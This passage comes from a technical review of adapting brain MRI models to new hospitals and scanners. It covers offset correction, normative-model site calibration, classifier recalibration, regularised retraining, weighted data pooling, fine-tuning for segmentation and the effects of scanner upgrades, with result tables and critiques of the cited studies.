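*Local Brain-Age* used a more flexible correction because a straight-line correction had failed for its voxel-level predictions. It divided 200 healthy people aged 18 to 90 into age bands, mostly five years wide, and subtracted each band's average gap at every voxel. This can correct errors that vary with age along a curve, but each band has only about 14 people, and few hospitals could recruit 200 healthy people for each scanner.

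*Brain age gap as predictor of disease progression in Parkinson's disease* tested three published models with two corrections on its own healthy controls and kept the most accurate combination, which had an MAE of 4.51 years. The chosen correction uses the controls' true ages, which artificially lowers this error. A fair test also needs controls who were not used for calibration. *Personalizing progressive changes to brain structure in Alzheimer's disease using normative modeling* calibrated on 70% of the controls from each ADNI site and kept the other 30% for comparison with patients.

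### How many local controls

That study used normative models, which work like growth charts. They predict the expected range of a measure, such as cortical thickness, for a given age and sex, and express each person's value as a deviation from that range. To add a site, the developer re-estimates only a few site-specific parameters.

Gaiser, Berthet and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating cortical thickness trajectories in children across different scanners*, tested how many scans adaptation takes. They fitted normative models to 42,993 people and adapted them to a Dutch study of children aged 6 to 17, scanned on two other machines. The table gives the squared prediction error divided by the error from guessing the mean, so guessing the mean scores 1.

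| Local scans used | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| 25 per site | 0.91 |
| 100 per site | 0.88 |
| Half the local study, without the reference models | 0.83 |

Performance levelled off at about 100 scans. Gaiser and colleagues recommend 25 as a workable minimum, with only a small loss compared with 100. All three errors are close to what guessing would produce, partly because children within such a narrow age range differ little by age.

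*Transferable conditional brain charts link cortico-subcortical structure to Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) estimates that adapting its model to a new hospital requires about 20 healthy people, because the method re-estimates only a few site offsets. Estimating the extreme centiles of a new chart would take thousands. *Brain morphology normative modelling platform for abnormality and centile estimation* describes a tool that always estimates the offset from local controls but estimates the spread between people locally only if there are at least 30 controls. With 30 controls, the estimated spread has a 95% chance of being within 25% of the true value.

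A hospital can check whether it has enough controls. *Normative Modelling in Neuroimaging* (2025) demonstrates this with 69 controls and a group of patients with epilepsy. It draws between 10 and 69 controls at random, calibrates the model and calculates the difference between patients and controls, then repeats this 1,000 times for each sample size. If the difference varies greatly between draws, the hospital needs more controls.

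### Recalibrating a disease classifier

A classifier's probabilities can be wrong at a new hospital even if it ranks patients well. *AdaptAD* (2026) tested a model for staging Alzheimer's disease on OASIS-3, which was not in the model's training data. The model overestimated the risk of impairment over the whole range, as did three comparison methods. Predicted and observed risk differed by 0.24 to 0.27 on average.

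*AdaptAD* attributes the pattern to the composition of the cohort. If only the proportion of patients has changed, the correction is

new odds = old odds × (local odds of disease / training odds of disease).

Suppose half the people in the training data had dementia but only 20% of those at the clinic do. The odds of dementia are then 1 in the training data and 0.25 at the clinic, so the model's predicted odds are multiplied by 0.25 / 1 = 0.25. A predicted probability of 0.80, or odds of 4, becomes odds of 1 and a probability of 0.50. The ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, stays the same.

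This formula cannot correct a scanner effect. To do that, the developer can fit a slope and an offset to the log-odds, using data from local patients and controls. Healthy controls alone are not enough, because the developer also needs to know what scores local patients receive.

### Retraining the last layer

Retraining the last layer can correct errors that no offset can fix. In the earlier example of a dataset rotated by 90°, training a new probe on the same features restores the accuracy that the old probe lost.

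The danger is overfitting. An encoder such as 3DINO produces 1,024 features per scan, and with 50 labelled scans a linear probe can nearly always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. A common remedy is to penalise changes from the old weights:

loss = error on local scans + λ × ‖w − w(old)‖².

A very large λ leaves the probe unchanged, while a λ of zero removes the influence of the original training data. The developer chooses λ by testing the probe on local scans held out from training.

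*AdaptAD* also suggests that changing every weight is often unnecessary. Its model performed as well with 3.53 million weights trained as with all 88.15 million. But both versions were trained on large research collections, so the result does not show how well either would perform if trained on a few dozen scans from a new hospital.

### Training on old and new data together

A developer who still has the original training data can combine them with the new scans. Wang, Erus and colleagues tested this in *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations* (2023) on Alzheimer's disease (2,095 people), schizophrenia (1,019) and brain age (11,601). They trained models on one group, such as an age band or a study, and tested them on another, with and without 10% of the new group in the training data. The models used the volumes of 145 brain regions rather than the images themselves,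 along with demographic, clinical, genetic and cognitive data where available.

With m people in the old data and n in the new, training minimises

(1 − w) × average loss on the old data + w × average loss on the new data.

If m is 1,000, n is 50 and w is 0.5, each new person counts as much as 20 old ones. Wang and colleagues explain the choice of w with an upper bound on the error in the new group:

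error ≤ best possible error + 4√[C × (w²/n + (1 − w)²/m)] + 2(1 − w)d.

C grows with the complexity of the model, and d measures how much the two groups differ. Raising w reduces the last term, which comes from learning on the wrong population, but enlarges the middle term because the result depends more on the few new people. Since C and d are hard to measure, the researchers chose w by cross-validation.

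The table gives some of their results, as AUC for the two diseases and MAE in years for brain age. The last column is for models trained only on 80% of the new group.

| Task | Old data → new group | New people added | Old data only | With 10% of new group | New group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | Under 65 → over 80 | 41 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Alzheimer's | Over 80 → under 65 | 31 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
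| Alzheimer's | AIBL → ADNI-1 | 36 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Schizophrenia | Penn → Munich | 30 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Schizophrenia | Penn → Utrecht | 20 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Brain age | UK Biobank → SHIP | 331 | 11.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Brain age | CARDIA → WHIMS | 109 | 15.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The AUC for Alzheimer's disease, averaged over all pairs of groups, rose from 0.94 to 0.95 for transfer between age groups and from 0.93 to 0.97 for transfer between studies. The brain-age error for transfer between studies fell from 8.1 to 4.8 years. Using 20% of the new group was not significantly better than using 10%. Eight existing adaptation methods, including adversarial training, did not significantly outperform ordinary training on the old data.

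The largest gains should be interpreted with caution. For schizophrenia, the average AUC between sites rose from 0.75 to 0.82, but without Utrecht it rose only from 0.76 to 0.78. The inputs included employment, marital status and IQ, with markers for missing values, so the models may have learned from the 20 people from Utrecht how that site recorded its patients rather than how its scanner worked. In the last row, the CARDIA participants were 42 to 61 years old and the WHIMS participants 64 to 79. A model trained only on people aged 61 or younger was bound to fail on the older group, and a simple offset might have removed much of the error.

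The comparison also doesn't show whether the weighting matters, because the baseline used no data from the new group. Pooling people from the original and new groups without weighting might have worked equally well. According to the abstract, the AUC for Alzheimer's disease was above 0.95 and the brain-age error was below 5 years in every target group, but several results don't meet these limits. For example, the brain-age error for one pair of studies was 7.5 years.

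### Fine-tuning for segmentation

Fine-tuning continues training an existing network on new scans. *On the Role of MRI Sequences in Cross-Dataset Generalization* (2026) found that fine-tuning on 10–20% of the new dataset brought brain tumour segmentation close to its upper limit, and more scans added little. The gain was larger when the original training data came from the older, less varied collection.

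*BrainIAC* (2026), a lesion-segmentation tool, not the encoder of the same name, updates itself after each scan that a user corrects. On one dataset, its overlap with the reference outlines rose from about 52% to 77% after about 30 scans. A user still had to supply a box and six correcting clicks for every test scan. For both tools, the number of outlined scans is more useful to know than the percentage of a dataset, because 10% of a large public dataset may be more than a hospital can label.

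### From adult to infant brains

In *Rewiring Development in Brain Segmentation* (2025), Dibble, Savardi and colleagues adapted an adult model to children up to two years old. Their two-level network, LODi, outlines seven brain structures and builds on LOD-Brain, the adult model from *Fighting the scanner effect in brain MRI segmentation* (2022).

1. The lower level works on a coarse version of the scan. The researchers trained it on 1,049 adult scans from 70 sites, so that it learned where the main structures lie relative to each other.
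2. They froze the lower level and passed its output to the upper level, which works at finer resolution. They trained the upper level from scratch on 677 infant scans.

The coarse layout of the brain changes less with age than its size, folding and contrast, so the upper level only has to learn the details from the infant scans. Unlike retraining the last layer, this also lets the upper level learn new features from the image.

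Dibble and colleagues tested LODi on 30 scans from two outside datasets, 20 of infants up to 15 months and 10 of newborns. LODi was more accurate than SynthSeg and LOD-Brain for nearly all structures. It also did better than the same network trained only on infant scans. This comparison is more informative because the two networks differed only in whether they were also trained on adult scans.

The reference outlines limit this evidence because they came from Infant FreeSurfer, the program that also produced the training outlines. LODi therefore had an advantage over SynthSeg and LOD-Brain, which had learned to outline as other programs do, and any errors LODi copied from Infant FreeSurfer would count as correct. The comparison with the network trained only on infants is fairer because that network had the same advantage. A further 1,219 test scans came from the same two projects as the training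 scans.

### Too few scans, or the wrong controls

Adaptation can make a model worse. In Wang and colleagues' data, only 28 people in the Alzheimer's group were Asian, so 10% was about three people. Adding them to a model trained on White participants lowered its AUC for Asian participants from 0.96 to 0.95. An ultrasound study, *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026), found that fine-tuning on two images significantly increased the error. Larger sets gave more consistent results, but none was significantly better than the unmodified model. Any comparison of adapted models should therefore include the unmodified one as a candidate.

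Controls of the wrong age cause a different error. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* found that mismatched ages systematically distorted the deviation scores of people with Alzheimer's disease. Based on the NESDA line, if a hospital recruited students with a mean age of 25 and used their offset for patients of 55, healthy people of the patients' age would appear about 7 years too young, and a real disease effect of 7 years would be hidden. Recruiting more students would make the offset more precise but would not correct this error.

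### Earlier sites and scanner upgrades

Fine-tuning on one hospital's scans lowers the error there, but accuracy elsewhere can fall because the loss doesn't include errors on other hospitals' scans. Keeping the old data in training, as Wang and colleagues did, should reduce this problem, but they report accuracy only for the new group. A developer should rerun the tests from the original sites after every update. Fitting only offsets or the last layer is safer in this respect, because each scanner can have its own while the shared encoder stays unchanged.

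A scanner upgrade can make any of these corrections obsolete. If new software makes every brain look 3 years older, predictions corrected with the old offset will be 3 years too high, and anyone scanned before and after the upgrade will appear to have aged an extra 3 years. Gaiser and colleagues' study replaced its scanner after the first round of scans, so they calibrated the two machines separately. They report that the resulting deviation scores were free of scanner effects.

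The most efficient way to measure the change is to scan the same people before and after the upgrade. If the difference between a person's two predictions has a standard deviation of 3 years, scanning ten people would measure the average shift with a margin of error of about 1.9 years. Using two separate groups of ten controls, with gaps as variable as those in NESDA, would give a margin of 6.4 years. The hospital has to scan the ten volunteers before the upgrade because the old scanner won't be available afterwards.
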